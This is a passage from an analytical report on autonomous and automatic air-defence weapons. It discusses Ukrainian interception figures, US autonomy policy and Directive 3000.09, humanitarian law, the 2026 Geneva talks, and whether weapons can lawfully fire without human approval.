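No independently measured success rate for any of these weapons appears to be public. In September, officials were withholding even the overall interception rate for jet drones, according to The Irish Times' *Russia's new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (2026). Figures cited by The Guardian and relayed by Fakti.bg put that rate at 50 to 60%, compared with more than 90% for older Shaheds. About a third of the jets got through in October, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). The General Staff claimed to have intercepted 871 of 1,126 jets (77.4%) and 91% of the other drones in the week of 22 to 28 November.

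These figures suggest that the defence improved, but they do not show that automation was the cause, because they combine the results of fighter aircraft, missiles, electronic jamming, gun teams and interceptors. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) credits a reorganised force of interceptor drones, but acknowledges that Ukraine has not disclosed what it changed.

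Results for single weapons are usually shares of a total or anecdotes. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps counted 16 Shaheds shot down in its area in September 2025, nine of them by interceptor drones (*50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility*, 2025). The count does not include interceptors that missed. In 2026 one unit destroyed five targets with five Bars interceptors, according to the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media (*Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*). Even a weapon that hits only 55% of the time would hit all five targets in about one of every 20 sets of five shots.

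All these rates have a more basic weakness as an argument for removing the operator. Where a person picked the target, a hit shows that the machine can fly and steer, but gives almost no information about what the machine would have picked by itself.

### Intelic's test in September 2026

Intelic, an Amsterdam software company, tested a longer chain of machines in late September at a disused Dutch airbase. Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes how Intelic's program, Nexus, combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras and identified a mock target as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone then checked the target with image recognition. A person made the final decision to launch an AI-guided interceptor, which then intercepted the target.

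Maurits Korthals Altes, the company's founder, said that the process could be fully autonomous. This is credible as far as the software goes, since the program had already produced everything except the decision to launch. It is also a sales claim about a mode that the company did not demonstrate on that occasion. Because machines did both the identification and the check, the person who approved the launch may have had little independent evidence to judge them by.

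Some Ukrainian units still pass on operational decisions by chat app or phone call. Intelic engineer Anika Kempter said that replacing these messages and calls saves minutes between detecting a target and trying to shoot it down. A drone flying at 600 km/h covers 30 km in three minutes, but less than 2 km if an operator takes ten seconds to approve a launch. Intelic's system can therefore save most of this time with the operator still in place.

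### American orders to field counter-drone weapons faster

US policy in 2026 has put more pressure on the officials who approve weapons than on the operators who fire them. In a memorandum of 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems. He asked for legal reviews within about ten days and allowed interim approvals where testing shows low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a further memorandum, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

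Neither provision takes a person out of an engagement. According to the Pentagon's release on the September memorandum, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, the memorandum leaves the existing rules for operational counter-drone use unchanged. The orders could still weaken human control earlier, when weapons are reviewed. A hurried review matters more for a weapon that fires automatically than for one that waits for approval. The services are also not allowed to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The effect of this rule will depend largely on whether they treat a software update that changes how a weapon selects targets as a material change.

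### The argument that the faster side wins

The pressures so far come from particular attacks. A more general argument is that a force must remove the operator because its opponent will. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article, makes this case for a limited class of decisions where speed settles the outcome. It rests on four premises:

1. Software can speed up every step except the human decision, so the person becomes the limit on speed.
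2. An opponent may be willing to let its machines decide.
3. Where one side acts at machine speed and the other doesn't, the faster side wins.
4. A person who cannot check the machine's work in time adds delay without adding safety.

The first premise holds only if the operator's decision is what delays the engagement. At its maximum chase speed of 250 km/h, MaXon's interceptor needs 144 seconds to fly 10 km, so a ten-second approval before launch adds about 7% to that time. Approval during the flight, as with LITAVR, may add no time. The premise is much more convincing for a gun that has six seconds to fire.

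The second premise is a guess about the opponent, and the time pressure in air defence does not depend on it. A jet drone leaves the defender the same six seconds whether a Russian officer or a computer chose its destination, because the time pressure comes from the drone's speed. The premise matters more in a duel, such as when two forces hunt each other's drone crews and a slow decision by one side gives the other time to strike.

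Speed also does not help a force that shoots at the wrong target. Suppose ten friendly aircraft pass a battery every night. A system that decides in one second and mistakes one friendly aircraft in ten for an enemy will fire on one a night, on average. If a ten-second check cut the error rate to one in 100, the battery would fire on one every ten nights. The check might also let more drones through, but the faster system is not necessarily better. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* goes further and supposes that decades of automating for speed have undermined national resilience, which is harder to defend than the narrower objection that a faster system may fire on more friendly aircraft.

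Defenders can also give operators more time. A sensor 40 km in front of a city gives four minutes' warning of a drone flying at 600 km/h. If two outer layers of defence each stopped half of the 40 drones in the earlier example, ten would reach the last layer, and two operators would have 48 seconds for each instead of 12. Ukraine's defence already has layers of this kind, and the most important one consists of aircraft flown by human pilots. Ignat told AFP that aircraft, especially F-16s, are the main defence against jet drones, and that a pilot can sometimes shoot down more than ten Shaheds in one sortie.

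Sensors and layered defences have limits. Ukraine relies partly on acoustic sensors, and jet drones may slip past some of them by making a silent final approach, according to *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026). Fighter pilots also often have to use their cannon because Ukraine has so few missiles. The competitive argument for removing the operator is strongest when a drone gets through unnoticed, because whatever gun is near the target then has only a few seconds to fire.

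The fourth premise describes a real failure. In a scenario from *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, an operator has time to read the machine's 94% confidence score but not to ask what accounts for the remaining 6%. But a worthless check can be a reason to repair it. The Cipher Brief's article accepts this and offers a choice: either slow or narrow the system until review is possible, or admit that the machine decides. Its author also concedes that most autonomous systems now in development or use lack the evidence needed to trust them. The article's best evidence comes from cyber defence, where a mistaken action is much less likely to kill anyone.

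### Why some forces have kept or restored the operator

Accidents, by contrast, have pushed forces to keep an operator. After Patriot's friendly-fire losses in 2003, commanders added a second check before each shot. This kind of correction depends on whether a mistake harms people or only machines. If an interceptor drone rams a friendly drone, the force loses two machines and may never investigate, so automatic drone defences could keep making mistakes without giving commanders a reason to restore the operator.

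Customers can also demand an operator, or at least manufacturers expect them to. Israel's Harop added an operator, which the original Harpy lacked. MaXon keeps a cancel function, which razomua.media calls essential for complying with rules on lethal autonomous weapons. F-Drones advertises complete autonomy and a human in the loop in the same announcement, apparently because it believes buyers want both.

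Cost is a less dependable reason to keep an operator than it used to be. A second look still makes financial sense when the interceptor is an expensive missile and the target may be one of the decoys that Russia mixes into its raids. Scarcity is another reason to check, since the United States has lost one-half to two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate carried in Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles*.

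If 100 out of 1,000 launches go towards false tracks, a force using $50,000 missiles wastes $5 million, while one using MaXon's $3,500 drones wastes $350,000. A reusable interceptor may waste almost nothing. *Ukraine puts its first home-built jet drone-hunter into service* (bne IntelliNews) describes one that can return to its launch point and fly again if it finds no target. Cheap interceptors therefore weaken the financial case for having an operator approve the launch, but not the case for having one approve the strike when the target might have people in it.

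### Different paths for different weapons

These weapons show no general trend towards removing the operator. Tank protection systems and Phalanx could fire without an operator's approval from the start. Patriot crews moved towards automatic mode after 1991 and away from it after 2003. Makers of loitering munitions added operators when they wanted the weapons to attack a wider range of targets. Ukraine has automated the piloting of its interceptors much faster than their choice of target, under pressure as severe as any that modern air defences have faced.

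Kyiv's turrets come closest to the pattern the slide predicts. Targets became faster, the time to fire shrank, and officials started to talk about eliminating the human factor a few months after describing a turret that needed a button press. But they may have been describing different models, and the phrase does not establish that anyone removed the button.

CSIS attributes the limits of autonomy in Ukraine mainly to technology that is not yet good enough. If so, many operators remain because software could not replace them, and better software could still lead to their removal. This explanation fits attacks on hidden vehicles better than simple interceptions. Robotican (2021) announced a demonstration for the US Department of Defense in which a drone with a net launched automatically when sensors detected an intruder, caught it and carried it away. Five years later, Intelic still had a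 person approve the launch.

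## What law and policy allow

No treaty requires a person to approve each launch, as a person did in Intelic's test. Existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but states have not agreed on a protocol specifically banning or restricting them. American rules, among the most detailed that are public, make it easier to field an automatic gun that defends a ship than a weapon that searches for targets.

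### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Neither edition requires a person in the loop. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon's design to leave the people who use it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where a force uses the weapon. A captain's decision to switch on Phalanx might be enough, while a drone that hunts lorries might need someone to look at each lorry. The wording could support either arrangement, so the standard rules out very little by itself.

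More specific clauses require a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or get further input from an operator. The controls must show trained operators what the system will do and what they have to do themselves. If Hawley is right that an officer readied Patriot's launchers in 2003 without realising that this would start an engagement, the system would have had trouble meeting that last requirement.

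Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not achieving the "lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The reviewers check the design, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the testing and the legal review. Before fielding, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

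A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs this review too, so a maker cannot avoid it by promising that crews will normally approve each shot. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The public knows very little about how the review works in practice. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss it for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks, though it saw evidence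 that the Pentagon was serious about having a process.

Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but he adds that the Pentagon has not said so directly. The directive only specifies whose approval a weapon needs and does not ban any class of autonomous weapon.

### The exemption for defensive weapons

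An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from the senior review if it attacks only "materiel targets" (equipment, not people) and is used for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. It must be protecting a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

Each of these conditions excludes some weapons or uses. A turret that shoots at people near a fence does not qualify because the targets must be materiel. A munition that seeks out distant radars does not qualify because it isn't local defence. A lone, slow drone that the crew sees ten minutes away is a doubtful case, because one drone is not a saturation attack and ten minutes' warning makes it not very urgent. A crewed fighter is probably a materiel target on an ordinary reading, because the weapon aims at the aircraft, even though hitting it may kill the pilot.

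The 2012 edition allowed supervised weapons to defend manned installations and platforms, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", a limit the 2023 edition words differently. The 2023 edition also covers networked defence, so the weapon no longer has to be on the base or ship it protects.

The revision also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog, provided that it shoots at equipment. The new exemption is broader than the one for crewed vehicles in one respect, because it does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. That is hard to justify when there is no crew aboard, because saving a crew is the best reason for letting a gun fire without approval.

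The table applies the 2023 text to some familiar weapons. These are readings of the wording, not official decisions.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode against missiles | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
| C-RAM over an occupied base | No | Supervised defence of an installation |
| Protection system on a crewed tank | No, if the crew counts as supervising it | The crew can usually stop only later shots |
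| Automatic missile battery protecting a town | Unclear | A town is not obviously an "installation" |
| Turret that fires at people near a fence | Yes | It targets people |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Yes | It is not local defence |

An exempt weapon must still go through testing and an ordinary legal review, and officials must document why it is exempt. Commanders may not use it outside the exemption without the senior approval that the exemption waived. The ordinary reviews are therefore the main check on an exempt counter-drone gun before it reaches a crew, and ExecutiveGov reported that Hegseth's September memorandum speeds them up.

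### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. The new edition is not classified, but the most recent public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's report.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a large change for planned strikes on land, but in air defence Phalanx has been able to work this way since 1980. The chapter also predicts that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

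That sentence is a forecast and does not authorise anything. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with an automatic gun that the department's own directive classes as autonomous. The official may not have been counting older weapons whose software follows fixed rules.

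*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The new directive must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's policy of accelerating military AI, but the memorandum does not otherwise specify its contents.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A supervised automatic weapon could meet that standard, and so could a weapon whose operator can act only after a wrong shot. An update that used only this standard would not require an operator to approve each engagement. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also puts accountability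 in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

No updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 edition is the latest whose contents are known. It isn't clear whether Hegseth missed the deadline or issued a text without releasing it.

The speed of the update worried Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. A summary from Gallego's office (2026) lists questions about friendly fire, civilians in countries that host American forces, and enemies who might provoke an accident so that the United States would lose its bases there. There appears to be no public reply.

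The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, has since surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, to see how closely developers follow existing guidance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey does not show how often weapons break the rules, because it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons. More worrying, only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches developers about the guidelines were filled in February.

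### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* described the command as already created, but it was still a plan in December. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October.

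Sources disagree on whether Congress must authorise a new combatant command. Vincent writes that it must. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), an article by a law firm, explains that the president can set one up under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The law firm's account is more specific because it cites the statute. Congress has some leverage in either case, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that congressional support for the command is weak.

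The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The published plans do not change who may approve a shot. But over time, an organisation with influence over money, testing and requirements could affect how many weapons the Pentagon builds with an automatic mode.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, so the legal question about an automatic gun is whether its users acted lawfully when they relied on it. The three tests that matter most appear in their fullest form in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles as customary law.

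**Distinction** means attacking only combatants and military objects. Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

**Proportionality** applies when the target is lawful but the attack may also harm civilians. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This comparison involves judgements of value as well as numbers, and there is no agreed way to weigh a warship against a fishing boat.

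**Precautions** are practical steps to reduce civilian harm. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack if they find the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the time available, so the law requires less checking from an operator who has four seconds than from one who has four minutes.

Applying these duties to automatic weapons depends on when the attack begins, which lawyers have not settled. If every burst is a separate attack, someone should make a judgement about each one, but often nobody can. If the attack begins when an officer switches the gun on, that officer can make the judgement, but must consider everything that might fly past until the gun is switched off. The second reading fits how crews use these weapons, but it becomes less plausible the longer the gun stays on, because an officer cannot realistically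 foresee a whole night's air traffic.

### The same gun in two places

The captain of a warship far from land, expecting sea-skimming missiles, might switch a close-in gun to automatic. The crew would first check that no friendly helicopter is flying, no civilian vessel is close enough for falling shells to hit, and no scheduled flight passes low overhead. Distinction is easy here because almost nothing else flies low and straight at a warship at 300 m/s. Little civilian harm is likely, and the advantage is the crew's survival. The crew would also have taken the precautions it can. If the captain turns the gun off once the threat has gone, the use looks lawful on all three tests.

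Airliners at cruising height would be out of the gun's reach. But if the ship were anchored under the approach to a coastal airport, 10 km from the runway, airliners descending at the usual angle of about 3 degrees would pass roughly 520 m above the sea (10,000 m × tan 3°).

Suppose the gun would wrongly fire at one passing aircraft in 100,000. At sea, with one helicopter passing each night, the risk of a wrong engagement is one in 100,000 a night. Near the airport, if 20 airliners land every hour, 160 pass over in an eight-hour night. With the same gun and error rate, the risk there is one in 625 a night, or about 9% over 60 nights.

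The crew could try to separate airliners from missiles by speed. An airliner coming in to land might fly at 80 m/s, so a minimum speed of 150 m/s would exclude it and still include a missile at 300 m/s. But an older Shahed drone flies at about 50 m/s. To engage the drone automatically, the crew would have to set the minimum below that speed. Airliners would then pass the speed test too, and only the tests of approach and path would protect them.

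The law sets no maximum error rate, but it requires the crew to take feasible precautions. Here, the crew could block the directions along the approach path, use automatic mode only for fast tracks, have an operator identify slow ones by camera, or move the ship. An officer who did none of these and left the gun on automatic at the lower speed setting would have a weak defence under the rule on precautions, perhaps even if no accident followed.

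If an automatic gun classifies an airliner as a missile and fires on it, the mistake falls mainly under the rules on distinction and precautions. Proportionality is less relevant because it weighs harm to civilians near a lawful target, and here the airliner is itself the target. An honest and reasonable mistake is not normally a violation of distinction or precautions. Whether it was reasonable depends on what the crew knew about the gun, including which harmless aircraft its settings would accept as targets.

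### Which defences would pass the Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross wants a treaty to make some of these choices in advance. After the November 2026 talks in Geneva, it urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Since 2021, it has proposed limits on the type of target, where and for how long the weapon is used, and how much force it can use. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time.

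Since no treaty sets the figures for these limits, the results in this table are estimates.

| Weapon in automatic use | The two bans | The other limits | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx at sea | Fixed rules; aims at missiles and aircraft | Opens fire at about 2 km; time depends on the crew | Passes if used briefly |
| Tank protection | Fixed rules; aims at projectiles | Very short range; no time to intervene in the first shot | Passes on targets, but strains the rule on intervention |
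| C-RAM and Iron Dome | Aim at munitions | Protect defined places | Pass, with care over debris |
| Aegis in Auto-Special | Harder to predict if many doctrine statements interact | Large area, which the statements can reduce | Passes only with narrow statements |
| Patriot | Misclassified an aircraft in 2003 | Large area, often with friendly aircraft in it | Doubtful outside cleared airspace |
| Original Harpy | Aims at radars | Long flight without an operator watching | Probably fails on supervision |
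| Munition that searches for soldiers | Targets people | Not relevant | Fails |

Most existing defences meet the proposal's requirements because of what they shoot at and how briefly they do so. The proposal therefore has the advantage of restricting dangerous uses without restricting every automatic gun. Tank protection systems are the hardest case. Their targets are about the least troubling of any weapon covered here, but the crew has no chance to stop a mistaken shot. A treaty would need either to exempt such systems or to accept limits set beforehand in place of live intervention.

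The ban on targeting people has the same gap as the American word "materiel", because a gun that aims at crewed aircraft targets an object even though people die if it hits. To narrow the gap, the Red Cross suggests that weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. This would rule out attacks on an airliner but not on a fighter whose pilot might be trying to surrender.

"Unpredictable" will probably cause more argument than any other term. The Jarrett's gun followed fixed rules, which are easier to examine than a neural network, and it still hit the Missouri. A useful test would be whether the user can foresee what the weapon will do where it is switched on, which depends as much on the surroundings as on the software.

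### What governments agreed in Geneva

Before the review conference, the expert group had agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the plan.

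After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the conference gave the experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Russian objections about procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a delay. Both descriptions are fair, because states had discussed the subject for more than a decade without agreeing to draft anything, and they could still produce a document that binds nobody. There is more support outside the convention. According to the Red Cross, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument.

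The governments that matter most for these weapons start from different positions:

- Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.
- Israel has told the expert group that autonomous functions could help forces comply with that law.
- Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase almost as flexible as the American standard.
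- China's 2018 position paper describes the weapons of concern as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A gun with an off switch falls outside that description, so China could support a ban and keep its automatic air defences.

### Whether a treaty should exempt defensive weapons

The expert group's definition covers defensive weapons too, so any exemption for them would have to be in the rules that follow it. According to The News International, the chair of the review conference expects the next two years to help settle which weapons states should ban and which they can permit under regulation, so the question of such an exemption is likely to come up again.

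There are good practical reasons for an exemption. Dozens of navies and armies own automatic defences, and few governments would join a treaty that made their ships easier to sink. The targets are mostly munitions, and requiring human approval in the last seconds before impact would effectively ban the defence. An explicit exemption would also reassure governments that a ban on weapons that hunt for targets could not later be extended to their defensive guns.

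The word "defensive" is a poor basis for an exemption. Additional Protocol I counts acts of violence against an adversary as attacks whether they are offensive or defensive, so an airliner has the same protection from both. Armies can also describe almost anything as defence. A munition that circles over enemy territory looking for radars protects the aircraft that follow it, and a turret that shoots at people protects the base behind it. In 2023 the United States extended its exemption to the defence of unmanned vehicles. An armed robot that drives into enemy territory and fires automatically at equipment that threatens it might therefore qualify, as long as someone supervises it, even from hundreds of kilometres away.

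The conditions in the American exemption for crewed ships and bases would work better than the label. A treaty could permit automatic fire at incoming munitions, close to what the weapon protects, during an attack, and with a supervisor who can switch the weapon off. It could exclude crewed aircraft unless a person had identified them. This rule would add some restrictions on Phalanx and more on Patriot, but both could still fire automatically at missiles. The main difficulty would be proving that a crew had left the weapon on after the attack ended, because navies do not readily hand over their engagement logs.

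## Whether a kill decision without a human is feasible

A treaty that let automatic guns fire at missiles would accept that some weapons can do without a person's approval. Supporters of greater autonomy can turn this into an argument for going further. It has three premises:

1. Weapons in service already carry out every step from detection to firing without approval.
2. The operator's remaining veto seldom changes the outcome, so removing it would change little.
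3. What works against missiles will also work against vehicles and people.

The conclusion is that a decision to kill without a human is feasible now. But "feasible" can mean at least four things:

- The weapon can find a target and fire with nobody involved.
- It hits the right things often enough.
- A force can use it lawfully.
- Someone remains answerable for what it does.

A landmine can fire without a human, but it will explode under a farmer as readily as under a soldier. Much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the four meanings of "feasible". Its evidence is mostly about weapons that can fire alone, but its conclusion sounds like a claim about all four meanings.

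### What weapons already do without approval

Existing weapons go some way towards showing that a kill decision without a human is feasible. Phalanx and tank protection systems can fire without approval, and the original Harpy can attack with nobody watching. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, whose crew can assign it an area instead of a particular target. The missile then searches for armoured vehicles, and its high-resolution radar reportedly lets it reject buses, cars and buildings. By their account, it was the only guided munition in service in 2017 that could select its own targets.

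The Conversation's *Killer robots already exist and they’ve been here a very long time* cites a much older precedent, the proximity fuse of the Second World War, which set off an artillery shell at a preset distance from its target. The fuse is a poor precedent for selecting targets because gunners had already aimed the shell, and the fuse only timed the explosion.

A more serious objection is that a person has to make a judgement before detection begins. The operator of a Brimstone must assess whether the search area contains civilians or friendly forces and program the missile accordingly, so its record shows how it performs within limits that a person has checked. The premise is true of the steps it lists, for targets such as missiles, radars and armoured vehicles. It does not show that a weapon could also assess the search area, and none of these weapons picks out individual people.

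### What a rarely used veto is worth

There is good evidence that operators often fail to stop a mistake. A tank's crew cannot stop its first automatic defensive shot. In several shootdowns, crews accepted a wrong identification of the target, and people in experiments often followed a machine that had failed.

An operator's veto can be valuable even if it rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a battery would engage 1,000 tracks, four of them airliners, and the operator blocks fire at two of the airliners without blocking fire at any real threat. The veto changes only 0.2% of the engagements, but it halves the number of airliners the battery fires at.

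Supervision also limits the harm from a fault that repeats. If a faulty setting made a gun shoot people who passed it, and ten passed each hour, a supervisor who switched it off after six minutes would limit the harm to one or two people. If nobody was watching for eight hours, the gun could shoot 80.

Removing one check can also weaken the others. Davidovic describes CODE, an American project in which one person directs a group of drones. On a search-and-destroy mission, the operator draws the search area, confirms the target and accepts the plan of attack. An operator who expects to confirm each target may draw the area generously to avoid missing anything. If the force later drops the confirmation but operators keep drawing areas as generously, the drones will be able to attack places that nobody checked carefully.

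The premise about the veto therefore holds for the last seconds before impact, when nobody could act in time. It is unproven for slower engagements, because armed forces do not appear to publish how often operators veto an engagement or how often those vetoes are correct.

### 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile

How often a weapon hits the right thing depends on what surrounds the target as well as on the weapon. In Iraq in 2003, by the Defense Science Board's count, coalition aircraft flew roughly 4,000 sorties for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Suppose each sortie gave the system one track to classify. If *R* is the number of friendly tracks for each hostile one, *f* the share of friendly tracks that the weapon wrongly engages, and *d* the share of hostile tracks that it engages, then

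share of engagements that are wrong = *R* × *f* / (*R* × *f* + *d*)

A weapon that engages every hostile track (*d* = 1) and one friendly track in 4,000 is right about 99.975% of friendly aircraft. But when there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile (*R* = 4,000), it engages one friendly aircraft per missile, so half of its engagements are wrong. Cutting that share to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 396,000.

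In that war, Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, yet 18% of its engagements were wrong.

Commanders can improve the result without improving the weapon. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. If 99 in every 100 friendly aircraft kept to corridors where automatic fire was off, *R* would fall from 4,000 to 40. Restricting the weapon to a narrower type of target lowers *f*, because fewer harmless objects can pass its tests. The table is based on the assumptions that this restriction cuts false alarms a hundredfold and that the weapon catches every hostile track.

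| Restriction | Friendly tracks per hostile track | False-alarm rate | Wrong engagements per 100 right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 100 |
| Return corridors | 40 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
| Only fast, steeply falling targets | 4,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 |
| Corridors and target type together | 40 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.01 |
| Automatic fire for only ten minutes around each attack | 8 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.2 |

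The last row assumes that the friendly flights and nine missile attacks were spread evenly over the 30 days of the war, and that commanders know when an attack is coming. The F/A-18 was lost after a false warning, so the restriction on automatic fire fails if the same fault both triggers that fire and supplies the target.

Each restriction also prevents the weapon from engaging some enemies. An attacker might fly down a return corridor, and a weapon limited to steeply falling objects would not engage a low cruise missile. The aircraft outside the corridors may also be unusually easy to mistake for enemies, because some have strayed there after damage or a radio failure. If the weapon wrongly engaged one in 100 of them instead of one in 4,000, the second row of the table would show 40 wrong engagements instead of one.

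Restricting the target type is difficult because the system can misidentify what it is tracking. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that with Iraq's air force grounded there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane. His advice was sound, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because Patriot had labelled it a missile. A useful rule has to depend on something the radar measures, such as speed.

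### Why a person is harder to classify than a missile

An automatic gun at sea benefits from limits on both where it operates and what it targets, since few harmless objects are nearby and even fewer behave like a missile. Neither advantage can be relied on when the targets are people.

| | Incoming missile | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Fast and on a fairly predictable path | Warm, slow and free to change direction; soldiers and civilians give similar signals |
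| Surrender | Impossible | Possible at any moment, by gesture, by voice or by dropping a weapon |
| Civilian status | The missile is always a weapon | Depends on the person's role and conduct, which can change |
| Context | Its course towards the ship settles most of the question | The same movement may be an attack, an escape or a search for a lost child |

Physical measurements of a missile are almost enough to establish whether the law permits attacking it. For a person, a camera may measure height, temperature and speed perfectly without establishing this. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect livestock, and a fighter may wear no uniform. Better sensors would help to find the rifle, but not to determine its owner's intent.

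The case for automatic fire is strongest when uniformed soldiers attack across open ground in a declared battle, because their appearance and location then reveal a good deal about who is a target. Even then, the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and they may look much the same to a heat sensor as soldiers who have stopped to take aim. Missile defences have never had to make that distinction, so their success is not evidence that a machine can make it.

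### Two sentry guns

Robotic sentry guns come closest to testing whether a weapon can decide to kill people without a human. These turrets detect and follow intruders, usually to protect a border or a base. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models in 2017: the South Korean Super aEgis II and SGR-A1, and the Israeli Sentry Tech.

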